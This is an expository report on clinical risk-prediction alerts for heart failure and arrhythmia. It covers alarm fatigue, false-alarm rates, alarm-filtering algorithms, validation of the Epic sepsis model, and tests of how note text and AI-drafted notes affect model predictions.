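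Pausing alerts for a patient after one goes off can reduce repeat alerts. Suppose the 74-year-old woman from the invented note sets off an alert at 08:00, and a nurse finds her no worse than yesterday. With scores every four hours, a 12-hour pause could prevent two more alerts, at 12:00 and 16:00. But if her breathing gets worse at 13:00, the pause would also block an alert about that. A sensible rule would end the pause early if her predicted risk rose well above its 08:00 level.

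A persistence rule sends an alert only when the risk stays above the threshold for two or more scores in a row. This removes alerts caused by a mistyped pulse or a loose sensor. It does little to reduce alerts for patients whose risk is always high, since their next score will be high as well. With scores every four hours, the rule delays every alert by at least four hours and misses any event that happens in the meantime. Lee and Chon suggest looking for sustained high scores in AF-Mamba, which makes sense for a score that stays high for hours. With hourly scores, waiting for a second one would use up the nominal one-hour warning, but the first high score often comes well over an hour before the event.

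Hospitals can avoid interruptions by using a ranked list instead of alerts. At each shift change, for example, a senior nurse could review the three patients at highest risk. This fixes the workload at nine reviews a day, equal to the number of alerts in the ward example, and schedules them when someone is free to do them. The list can work even if the risk estimates are poorly calibrated, as long as they rank patients well. However, with a review every eight hours, a patient whose risk jumps at a random time waits four hours on average. The nurse will also review patients at little risk on a quiet day, and on a bad day may miss a fourth patient who needs help.

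### Separate thresholds for heart failure and arrhythmia

Worsening heart failure usually develops over days, so an alert can wait for a second high score or the next daily list. For patients at home, a phone call the same day is usually soon enough. The threshold should depend on what staff will do when they receive an alert. Weighing a patient and asking about sleep takes little effort, and a nurse might reasonably do it for 20 patients to find one who is getting worse, which implies a threshold of 5%. Raising the diuretic dose without an examination would need a much higher threshold, because too much of the drug can dehydrate the patient.

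Doctors usually respond to an AF alert with an ECG or longer monitoring. They start an anticoagulant only after confirming the rhythm, so a false alert mainly leads to an unnecessary test. A fairly low threshold is therefore reasonable after a stroke, when finding AF would change the treatment. The alert need not interrupt anyone, since the test can normally wait for the next ward round. A very fast heart rate needs a quicker response, but a monitor can detect that without a prediction.

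Ventricular arrhythmias are very rare, but the benefit of catching one is very large. In the earlier calculation, with one case per 1,000 ward patients a day, the model sent about 125 false alerts for each true one. Those alerts have a positive net benefit only if one true alert does more good than 125 false ones do harm. That may well be the case if staff respond by attaching a monitor, which does little direct harm and could save a life. On a 30-bed ward, the model would flag about three patients a day, which might also be manageable. But each new monitor adds its own alarms, which nurses also have to answer.

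## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

When a model selects a patient for heart monitoring, the patient joins a ward where monitors may already sound all day. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) cites up to 152 alarms per patient per day outside intensive care in children's hospitals, with as few as 1% clinically important. These alarms are sounds or lights from a bedside monitor or telemetry (a portable ECG that transmits to a central screen), not alerts from a prediction model. Like false alerts, alarms that need no action can cause alarm fatigue.

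### How many alarms are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco over the 31 days of March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse researchers then compared 12,671 arrhythmia alarms with the stored heart and blood pressure tracings, and judged 88.8% of them false.

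| Alarm | Number | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower, usually harmless run) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

One patient with a weak ECG signal produced 5,725 of these alarms. Even if all of them were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

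True alarms often needed no treatment either. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the remaining 168 lasted 30 seconds or more, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. Those 12 were roughly one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, from the other patients. They occurred in six people, five of whom died.

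Researchers distinguish false alarms from non-actionable ones, which may be accurate but don't need a response. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable.

Newer studies still find frequent alarms, but it is unclear whether monitors have become more accurate. *Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* reports averages of about 123 alarms per bed per day in ordinary units and 142 to 157 in COVID-19 units. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) reports that 71% of the 5,037 ventricular tachycardia alarms in a public collection from three US hospitals were false. The proportion was lower in *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring*, where 190 of 601 alarms from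 standard monitors were false. However, only nine of those 601 alarms were for sustained ventricular tachycardia, and six of the nine were false. The studies covered different patients and types of alarm, so the lower proportion may not reflect better equipment.

### How false alarms change behaviour

False alarms can slow a response by reducing trust or by taking up time. They can also lead staff to turn alarms off.

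*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, by Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, cites laboratory experiments from 1995 in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or answer them more slowly. One was on probability matching, people's tendency to answer about the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. A nurse who thinks 30% of alarms are true, and answers 30% of them at random, will miss 70% of the real emergencies.

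Nurses don't choose at random which alarms to answer, though. In the study that Healio describes, nurses on a general children's unit did not respond to 67% of alarms. If only 1% of alarms mattered, nurses who strictly matched their response rate to that share would have left 99% unanswered.

Interruptions can cause delays even when nurses trust every alarm. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (2025), Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues counted 396,011 alarms at three Swedish emergency departments in two months. The two larger departments had 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour. About 85% of all the alarms were technical, for problems such as a loose electrode. In interviews, staff described constant interruptions and uncertainty about who should respond. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a November 2026 review, cites research in which 75% to 79%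 of intensive care nurses reported alarm-related stress and sleep disturbance.

Turning alarms down or off is more dangerous than responding slowly because it also affects later alarms. The Massachusetts Nurses Association's *Alarm Fatigue Plagues Hospitals* (2011) reports that investigations of deaths often found that nurses had set the volume low to reduce noise. In a Rio de Janeiro intensive care unit in 2012, only 10 of 227 recorded alarms were for arrhythmias because most arrhythmia alarms were not enabled, according to *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*.

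### Measured response times

Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at a US children's hospital in 2012 and 2013. For alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they measured how long it took a nurse to enter or look in. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives the observed median response time and the estimate from a statistical model, both in minutes.

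| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, observed | Intensive care, modelled | Ward, observed | Ward, modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.8 | 7.7 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 5.3 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, responses clearly slowed as the number of earlier alarms rose, although the group with the most earlier alarms contained only 27 alarms. The ward results are less clear. The observed median response time was shortest in the group with the most earlier alarms, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

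This is consistent with alarm fatigue but doesn't prove it. The study was too small to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and a nurse may reasonably wait longer when a child she has just checked sets off the same alarm again. The study included only five alarms for critical arrhythmias, all invalid, so it can't show how quickly nurses respond to ventricular fibrillation.

A later study by Bonafide's group, which filmed the care of 100 children in 2014 and 2015, comes closer. Just 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports a typical response time of 10.4 minutes, but 1.2 minutes for alarms that signalled a lethal arrhythmia. Response times rose by 15% with each hour of a shift, which would double them in five hours if the increases compound. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded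 faster when they had only one patient or had already answered an alarm that needed intervention.

Bonafide suggested that years of exposure to alarms may matter more than exposure in the past two hours. If so, a ward that halves its alarms might not see faster responses for a long time, and a short trial could miss the benefit.

The Swedish study found a much smaller effect for serious alarms. The median time to confirm an alarm on the monitor was 11 seconds at the highest level and 132 seconds at the next. Technical alarms rose from about 100 an hour at 5 am to 350 in the afternoon. The study estimated that 250 extra alarms an hour would add about two seconds to the median for the most serious alarms and 52 seconds for the less serious ones. However, confirming an alarm doesn't show that anyone examined the patient, and staff also have other work during busy hours, which may explain some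 of the delay.

### Deaths linked to alarms

In 2010 a patient at a US hospital died after a series of low heart rate alarms that nobody working on the unit remembered hearing. Drew and colleagues quote a federal investigation that concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

National counts of alarm-related events are old and include events with causes other than alarm fatigue. The Joint Commission (2013), which accredits US hospitals, had 80 alarm-related deaths in its database. ECRI (2013), a patient safety organisation, says these deaths came from 98 events reported between January 2009 and June 2012, and that such events are under-reported.

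The most quoted figure is 566 deaths in a database of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. Sources disagree about the years it covers and the cause of the deaths. Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* dates the deaths from January 2005 to June 2010 and calls them alarm-related. *Decreasing Inappropriate Telemetry Use via Nursing-Driven Checklist* dates them from 2005 to 2008 and attributes them all to alarm fatigue. The Massachusetts Nurses Association counts only 216 manufacturers' reports of monitor-related deaths for the 2005 to 2010 period, perhaps because it includes fewer kinds of device.

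Not all alarm-related deaths are caused by alarm fatigue. *Physiologic Alarm Management* (Lacker, 2011) describes a search of Pennsylvania's safety reports from June 2004 to December 2010 that found 187 reports of deaths mentioning monitoring equipment. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority analysts linked 35 of these to the management of alarms. Only nine of the 35 involved alarm fatigue, according to the nurses' association.

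A dead battery or a badly connected lead can also stop an alarm from reaching anyone. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites an analysis in which human errors of this kind and communication failures accounted for about 47% of reported telemetry incidents. The review appeared in June 2026 but still relies on the death counts from 2005 to 2012. These counts can't give a death rate, because hospitals don't report every case and a report rarely proves that a faster response would have saved the patient. The problem remains a regulatory concern, and the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) include safer alarm systems from January 2026.

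### Overridden alerts in electronic records

Electronic records also produce warnings, for example when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. Doctors can override these warnings with a click, and they routinely override most of them. The override rate is an imperfect measure of fatigue because it includes correct dismissals as well as careless ones.

Any link between overrides and the number of alerts is hard to interpret for the same reason. On the 30-bed ward in the earlier example, lowering the threshold doubled the number of alerts, but only about 3% of the added alerts were true. Fully attentive staff would dismiss nearly all of the added alerts, so the override rate would rise even without fatigue. A fairer test would compare responses to alerts with the same predicted risk on busy and quiet days.

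The share of alerts that clinicians override can fall even as the number of alerts rises. This happened at the two emergency departments that added a language model to their sepsis alerts, for reasons that remain unclear.

Ignoring a bedside alarm can also be correct. In the children's unit that Healio describes, nurses who did not respond had often judged that the child needed no further assessment or treatment. In San Francisco, all 4,361 alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm were audible, although guidelines recommend no treatment for it in hospital. None of these alarms was associated with an emergency call for a cardiac or respiratory arrest.

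### From bedside alarms to model alerts

A prediction model's alerts are far less frequent than monitor alarms. Each day, the 30-bed ward would receive about nine alerts, while a single monitored patient can set off more than 100 alarms. Bonafide and colleagues found slower responses after one patient had set off 30 or more non-actionable alarms in two hours. No sensible alert system would approach that rate, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of nine alerts a day.

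Loss of trust is more likely to carry over to the ward model. About one in eight of its alerts is true, close to the 12.9% of alarms that needed action in the children's intensive care unit. Staff may also underestimate the model's reliability, because they may not see its correct alerts confirmed. A nurse can often see within seconds whether a monitor's alarm was right, but the model's alert may refer to an event 20 hours away, on someone else's shift.

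Suppose nurses work 12-hour shifts and true alerts precede events by 0 to 24 hours, with all intervals equally likely. On average, a nurse has six hours left when an alert arrives, so only a quarter of true alerts will be followed by the event before the shift ends. A model with a PPV of 12.5% would appear to nurses to have one of about 3%. Telling staff later which alerts were followed by an event would correct this impression.

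A slow response to an early alert should do less harm than a slow response to a monitor alarm, because ten extra minutes hardly matter when fluid has been building up for days. The greater risk is that nobody acts on the alert at all. Unlike a monitor, which may keep sounding until someone silences it, a message can sit unread beneath newer ones.

Alarms already on the ward can also distract nurses from model alerts. At the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied, most clinical alarms sent a text to the nurse's phone with a room number and the word "monitor", but no information about the patient. A nurse could easily miss an alert about worsening heart failure sent to the same phone. Nurses may therefore respond poorly even to a model with few false alerts if the ward has many other alarms.

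### Fewer monitored patients, better limits and short delays

The simplest way to reduce alarms is to stop monitoring patients who don't need it. One hospital study cited in *Decreasing Inappropriate Telemetry Use* found that only 24% of telemetry days were appropriate. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites research on low-risk patients admitted with chest pain. Telemetry changed their treatment in 0.2% of cases and produced 4.7 alarms an hour. If each patient wore a monitor for one day, that would be about 56,000 alarms for every patient whose treatment changed. The same source links standardised monitoring to lower use, lower costs and better clinical outcomes, but this association doesn't prove that the stricter criteria caused the improvement.

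For patients who do need monitoring, staff can adjust the alarm limits. One San Francisco patient with persistent AF had a pulse of 130 to 135, just above the default limit of 130. Over a six-day stay, the monitor produced 15,296 alarms for the AF and 15,433 for the fast pulse, or 211 an hour in total. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have set the AF alarm to silent and raised the pulse limit to 150. They also found that staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting, which helps it recognise paced beats, for only a third of patients with pacemakers.

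Johansson and colleagues cite studies in which adjusting alarm limits and properly preparing the skin under the electrodes cut heart-related alarms by 9% to 50%. Training has had more modest effects on behaviour. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses silenced, delayed, ignored or switched off without dealing with the cause fell from 61.1% to 53.1% after they received the manual. The November 2026 review cites a study in which alarm fatigue fell after training that included individual alarm settings. But the training also reduced false alarms, so it is hard to tell which change helped.

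A short delay gives brief events time to end before the alarm sounds. Among the 168 true ventricular tachycardia alarms in San Francisco, a 10-second delay would have silenced 143 and a 30-second delay 156. With either delay, all 12 sustained episodes would still have triggered an alarm. But 30 seconds is a quarter of the two minutes guidelines allow for delivering a shock, so the shorter delay looks much better. The monitor could still record short runs for a doctor to review.

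Delaying alarms or widening their limits can also remove useful warnings. Shah and Senapati warn that staff can miss events if they widen the limits too far. *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home* reports that three patients had a serious complication during monitoring or within a day after it ended. Without filtering, the system would have sent 17, 22 and 34 alerts in the 24 hours before those complications. Filtering by severity and duration would have reduced these to 0, 3 and 8. Two patients would have had a more manageable number of alerts and one would have had none, though some of the original alerts may have been unrelated to the complications.

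### Algorithms that silence false alarms

A filter checks the tracings when a monitor detects an arrhythmia and silences the alarm if it appears false. Movement can look like ventricular tachycardia on an ECG, but it doesn't stop the arterial pulse, so an early algorithm checked alarms against blood pressure tracings. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* reports that this algorithm silenced 59.7% of false alarms, along with 9.4% of true ventricular tachycardia alarms and no other true alarms.

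The best recent filters do better than earlier ones. In *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026) trained a neural network to reconstruct pressure and pulse waveforms as well as classify alarms, to reduce the chance that it would classify movement as an arrhythmia. It kept 95.8% of true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it kept were true. On the public collection's test set of 137 true and 345 false alarms, these rates imply that it silenced about 87% of the false alarms and six of the true ones.

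Syed and Yasaei's filter can keep an alarm, silence it or defer it for review. The user sets a limit on the share of silenced alarms that may be true. With a limit of 5%, the filter silenced 74.8% of false alarms and 1.5% of true ones on the same test set. The guarantee behind that limit assumes that alarms are independent, which is doubtful when several come from the same patient.

With a slightly looser limit of 10%, the filter silenced 690 of 4,323 true alarms, or about one in six, in a larger set of tests that used each alarm three times. It still met the limit, which applies to the share of silenced alarms that are true, because those 690 were only 6.8% of the 10,138 alarms it silenced. False alarms outnumbered true ones by about 2.5 to 1, so a small share of the silenced alarms was a large share of the true ones. A hospital should therefore check what share of true alarms a filter silences.

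Ramachandran (2026), in *SigmaMedStat*, reports on a filter that suppressed many true alarms along with the false ones. The filter used the last 60 seconds of 498 recordings covering several types of arrhythmia alarm. It correctly rejected 288 of 340 false alarms (85%) but kept only 93 of 158 true ones (59%). The share of alarms that were true (PPV) doubled from 32% to 64%, so staff would have found the alarms much more trustworthy even though the filter had silenced 65 real ones.

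The model's misses included a true asystole alarm and a true alarm for a fast ventricular rhythm, each of which it rated more than 99% likely to be false. Sending only uncertain cases to a nurse would not have caught either. A lower threshold would catch more true alarms but also let through more false ones, and Ramachandran accepts that the sensitivity is too low for the filter to work alone.

At the San Francisco rate of 12 sustained episodes a month, a filter that lost 4% of true alarms would hide about one episode every two months if misses were random, and one that lost 41% would hide about five a month. Long episodes may be easier to recognise, which would make both estimates too high.

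These 2026 filters have been tested only on stored recordings. Klopfenstein and colleagues point out that it is unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms reduces fatigue or improves responses. Any benefit to patients is therefore still an assumption, although the tests have measured how many true alarms the filters lose.

Better sensors might avoid some of this trade-off, but a lower false alarm rate does not always mean fewer alarms overall. In the comparison with standard monitors, a wireless ECG patch produced one false high-priority alarm, compared with eight from the standard monitors. The patch also correctly reported 361 episodes of very fast but otherwise normal rhythm, compared with nine for the standard monitors. Across both priority levels, the patch produced 2,244 alarms and the standard monitors 601.

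Missing alerts can also harm patients, and they are harder for staff to notice than excessive alarms. Fierce Biotech's *FDA elevates Philips cardiac telemetry recall over unflagged ECG alerts* describes software for wearable heart monitors that failed to send some recorded events, including episodes of AF and ventricular tachycardia, to clinicians for full review between July 2022 and July 2024. The FDA received reports of 109 injuries and two deaths linked to the problem.

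## Tests before the model alerts staff

A hospital can find bad labels, risk estimates that are too high and most sources of false alerts before a model starts alerting staff. It makes sense to run the quickest checks first, since writing down who will act on an alert takes an afternoon and a trial on current patients can take a year.

| Check | Question | Data | Measure | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
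| Intended use | Who gets the alert, and what can they do? | Interviews, staff rotas | Time needed and time available | Nobody can name an action |
| Validation | Does the model work on this hospital's recent patients? | Past records | AUROC, calibration, net benefit | No net benefit even after recalibration |
| Text tests | Do harmless edits change the risk? | Past notes with edits | Change in risk, share of patients crossing the threshold | A new template changes who gets an alert |
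| Subgroups | Who gets worse predictions? | Past records, split by group | Sensitivity and calibration in each group | One group does much worse and no correction helps |
| Silent trial | Does the model work on live data? | Live records, output hidden | The same, plus delays and missing scores | Results fall well below validation |
| Usability | Do staff make better decisions with it? | Simulated cases | Correct decisions with and without the alert | Staff follow alerts that are plainly wrong |
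| Outage plan | What happens when the model fails? | A rehearsed failure | Time until staff know | Staff read a missing score as a low one |

Before anyone sees the test results, the hospital should set a numerical threshold for each reason to stop, because a team that has spent a year on a model will find it hard to reject it after seeing the results.

### Intended use

*AI as an intervention*, a paper on developing clinical models, recommends starting with the patient outcome that should improve and working backwards to the prediction. For worsening heart failure on a ward, the result might be:

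> At 08:00 and 16:00, the heart failure nurse receives a list of inpatients with at least a 10% risk of a worsening heart failure event in the next 48 hours. The nurse examines each patient within two hours and can ask the ward doctor to change the diuretic dose the same day.

This fixes the index times, prediction window and threshold for every later test. It also reveals practical problems, such as a Saturday list that nobody reads because the heart failure nurse works only on weekdays, or an alert that adds nothing because the ward doctor has usually changed the dose before the list arrives.

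A model can suit one use better than another. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. At the thresholds they used, staff would have to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours, but only four to eight to find one who developed it at any time in the stay. The model therefore looks better suited to choosing patients for a watchlist than to sending urgent messages.

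### Validation on other and later patients

A hospital that buys a model can use its own past records for external validation, provided the developer did not train on them. A hospital that builds its own model needs another hospital's records for this, and should also test the model on its own patients from a later period than the training data. Randomly splitting records from the same years is a weaker test, because patients from the same month, with the same doctors and note templates, end up in both the training and test sets. In either case, the test records must show only what was visible at the index time, or leakage will make the model look better than it is.

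Medical practice can change quickly enough to make a model inaccurate. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of sepsis, whose official definition changed from signs of inflammation to signs of organ failure, which altered who counted as a case. Something similar could happen in heart failure if a hospital opened a day clinic for intravenous diuretics. Many episodes of worsening heart failure would no longer lead to admission, so a model trained on admissions would predict too many admissions.

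An AUROC alone would probably not reveal that problem. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of clinical AI after development. In one, calibration got worse while the model's ranking of patients stayed fairly stable. Recalibration may be enough if only the probabilities are wrong, but the hospital should stop using the model if the ranking has collapsed.

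The alert threshold needs a local test too. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which Epic's model caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold. The thresholds differed even though all four health systems had already used local training to adjust the model to their own patients.

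### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model used structured data. Epic had developed it on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. A later study of two Houston emergency departments, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, reports that the model had earlier shown a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12% in admitted patients at the standard thresholds. Among 1,000 stays with a sepsis rate of 7%, the model would flag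 about 190. About 23 of those would involve sepsis, and the model would miss the other 47 sepsis cases.

Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which the researcher considered imprecise. Kamran and colleagues' later study of the same model showed that the choice of which predictions to count could explain a gap of this size by itself.

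Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false positives. That is true, but it would also miss more than two-thirds of the cases and leave the AUROC at 0.63.

Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. In the same review, Epic's model for unplanned readmission came much closer to its reported performance, with an AUROC of 0.70 compared with Epic's figure of 0.73. A developer's figures can therefore be roughly right, but a hospital can't tell whether they are without testing the model.

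Epic released the second version in 2022. It replaced a simple regression with a large set of decision trees. Wong and colleagues found it better than the first version in all four health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

Old versions can stay in use for a long time. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, and more than 100 still used the first.

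### Tests of the text

The Epic case involves structured data, where a potassium of 5.1 looks much the same in any hospital. Notes can change even when the patient's condition has not. To test for this, a hospital can copy a set of past notes, change one thing in the copies, run the model again and compare each patient's two predicted risks.

Some edits should leave the risk alone and others should move it in a known direction. These examples use the invented note about the 74-year-old woman:

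| Edit | Expected effect on risk |
|---|---|
| Rename or reorder the headings | None |
| Replace "SOB" with "short of breath" | None |
| Change "Mother had AF" to "Father had AF" | None |
| Delete text copied from earlier notes | Little |
| Change "3 pillows" to "1 pillow" | Fall |
| Change "denies syncope" to "reports syncope" | Rise |

The average change is a bad measure because rises and falls cancel out. If an edit raises the predicted risk by four points for half the patients and lowers it by four for the rest, the average change is zero. The hospital should report the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and the share of patients whose predicted risk crosses the alert threshold.

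Suppose a hospital adds the line "Atrial fibrillation: yes / no" to every admission note. A model that counts words would then find atrial fibrillation in every patient. The hospital can catch this by pasting the new template into old notes before staff start using the template. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) is a useful example of such tests, although its software removes names and dates from notes and does not predict risk. The researchers changed one feature at a time in 300 notes. When they changed the format of patients' names, the share of identifying details found by the version trained on real hospital notes fell by up to 19.2 percentage points. The version trained on synthetic notes never lost more than 4.6 points, which suggests that the first version had learned its own hospital's formatting.

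**Copied passages.** Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, built software that removes template text and keeps only the first copy of repeated passages. It cut total text by 47.3% in a sample of 1,000 patients at Stanford. When models used the shortened notes instead of the originals, their F1 scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.018 on outcomes including 30-day readmission and heavy bleeding after childbirth.

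This is reassuring about how much predictive information the copied text contains. It does not show what happens when a hospital changes the notes that an existing model reads, and the F1 score can stay stable while predictions for individual patients change a lot. None of the outcomes was worsening heart failure or arrhythmia. A copied "awaiting first dose of furosemide" probably matters more for a 48-hour forecast than for one of those outcomes, survival five years after a liver transplant.

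A hospital can test how late notes affect the model by delaying every note by four, eight and twelve hours and counting the events it still catches. *Predicting seizure recurrence after an initial seizure-like episode from routine clinical notes* reports that, in a widely used Boston database, doctors had not finalised about 5% of admission notes by the time of the event that models try to predict, and concludes that models based on notes are a poor fit for short-term outcomes. That conclusion seems right for ventricular arrhythmia but too strong for heart failure, where a note that arrives eight hours late may still come days before the event.

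The same paper points out that long notes can exceed a model's input limit. Its typical note had 1,019 tokens (words or parts of words), so a model limited to 512 would miss about half of it, perhaps including the whole plan. Moving the pillow line from the top of a note to the bottom would show whether the model still uses it.

**Missing notes.** Deleting one type of note at a time, such as all nursing notes, shows how much the model depends on each type. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, but it is dangerous if the predicted risk drops because the model treats missing notes as a sign that the patient is well. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for changes in when staff record information and what they record. Such a shift could happen overnight if a hospital replaced its written nursing notes with tick boxes.

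**Negation.** The usual test fills template sentences with different symptoms, as in "denies [symptom]" and "no [symptom] since Tuesday". It needs more than one wording, because *Evaluating the Robustness of Adverse Drug Event Classification Models Using Templates* (2024) found that the same model could do well on negation or another skill in one sentence and badly in another. The test sentences should include real mistakes, like the missing space that made Chae and colleagues' home-care software miss the word "denies".

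Typing errors matter most when the meaning depends on one word. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tested a small model on several kinds of text with 20% of the characters corrupted. The model changed its decision on no more than 3% of short medical triage cases, because the undamaged words still gave enough clues, but it changed 28% of its answers on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Like the triage cases, a very ill patient's note contains many signs of trouble, so typing errors are probably less likely to change the decision there than in a note whose only warning is "was 1 last month".

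**Another language or specialty.** Edited notes are a poor substitute for real ones in this test, since machine translation tends to produce tidier text than doctors do. A quick first check is to count how many medical terms in the new clinic's notes were absent from the model's training notes. Kotula and colleagues kept only concept codes that had appeared in at least five admissions in Chicago, so terms used only by the Wisconsin doctors did not affect their model's predictions. This count would miss a familiar abbreviation with a new meaning, such as PND in an ear, nose and throat clinic, so someone from the clinic should also read a sample of the notes the model scores highest.

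### Notes drafted by AI

AI scribes, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note, are changing the text of clinical notes faster than any template has. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* mentions a US practice group where scribes drafted more than 2.5 million notes in a year. A risk model trained on notes from 2020 has no notes written this way in its training data.

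Ambient scribes change which facts reach the record. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, the scribe's notes were longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptoms. The scribe often missed the physical examination because doctors had not described their findings aloud. In heart failure, for example, a doctor may press a swollen ankle without mentioning the swelling. The effect on note length varies. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which scribes were associated with shorter notes.

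*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed. The drafts often used patients' everyday words, and clinicians tended to replace them with medical terms. A risk model run on drafts, or at a hospital where doctors sign drafts without editing them, would therefore receive different language from one run on edited notes.

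Errors in AI-drafted notes can be hard to spot because the notes read so well. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026) lists errors that testers can plant in a note, including an invented normal examination finding. Common measures of note quality count shared words or medical concepts, and the invented finding can even raise the concept score. For a heart failure model, the obvious finding to plant is "lungs clear, no ankle swelling". If adding it lowers a patient's predicted risk from 15% to 5%, the hospital needs to know how often its AI scribe invents such findings.

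AI-written text also affects other AI systems that read it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) inserted AI summaries of earlier notes into the records of 300 hospital stays and had language models write an account of each stay. When inserted text made up half the record, the main model's accounts were rated 0.47 points less accurate on a five-point scale with AI summaries than with the same amount of copied human text. Having an AI reword copied notes without changing their content did no measurable harm, so the loss came from what the summaries contained.

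Their second experiment is more worrying for arrhythmia models. They had an AI add an unsupported diagnosis to a note as an open possibility. The main model repeated it in 25% of its accounts when the diagnosis often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16% when it rarely does. The usual quality scores did not change. A doctor who reviewed 24 cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. The model had repeated seven of those 14, and five of the seven would probably have led to unnecessary tests or other changes in care.

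Liu and colleagues measured written summaries, not risk scores, so the effect on a prediction model is unknown. A hospital can easily test this by adding "possible paroxysmal AF" to the notes of patients with no sign of it and measuring how much their predicted risk rises. For a sample of recent visits, it can also run the model on both the AI draft and a note the doctor wrote without it. Old records can't replace this second test because they predate AI scribes.

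### Patients with less in their notes

A model can work well overall but badly for one group of patients. The usual check is to compare results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Wong and colleagues did this for the second version of Epic's sepsis model and found no group with results much better or worse than expected from its sepsis rate. They compared AUROCs and typical scores, which doesn't show whether a given score means the same risk in each group.

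The hospital should also break down the model's results by how much text each patient had at the index time. Patients may have little text because they arrived an hour ago, because they are not very ill, or because they and the doctor do not share a language. To separate these reasons, the hospital should compare patients at the same point in their stay, for example at 24 hours. AI scribes could widen the differences between patients' notes. In the general practice study, the scribe's summaries were worse for patients who switched languages during the visit, and according to the emergency medicine review, speech recognition errors particularly affect under-represented groups of speakers.

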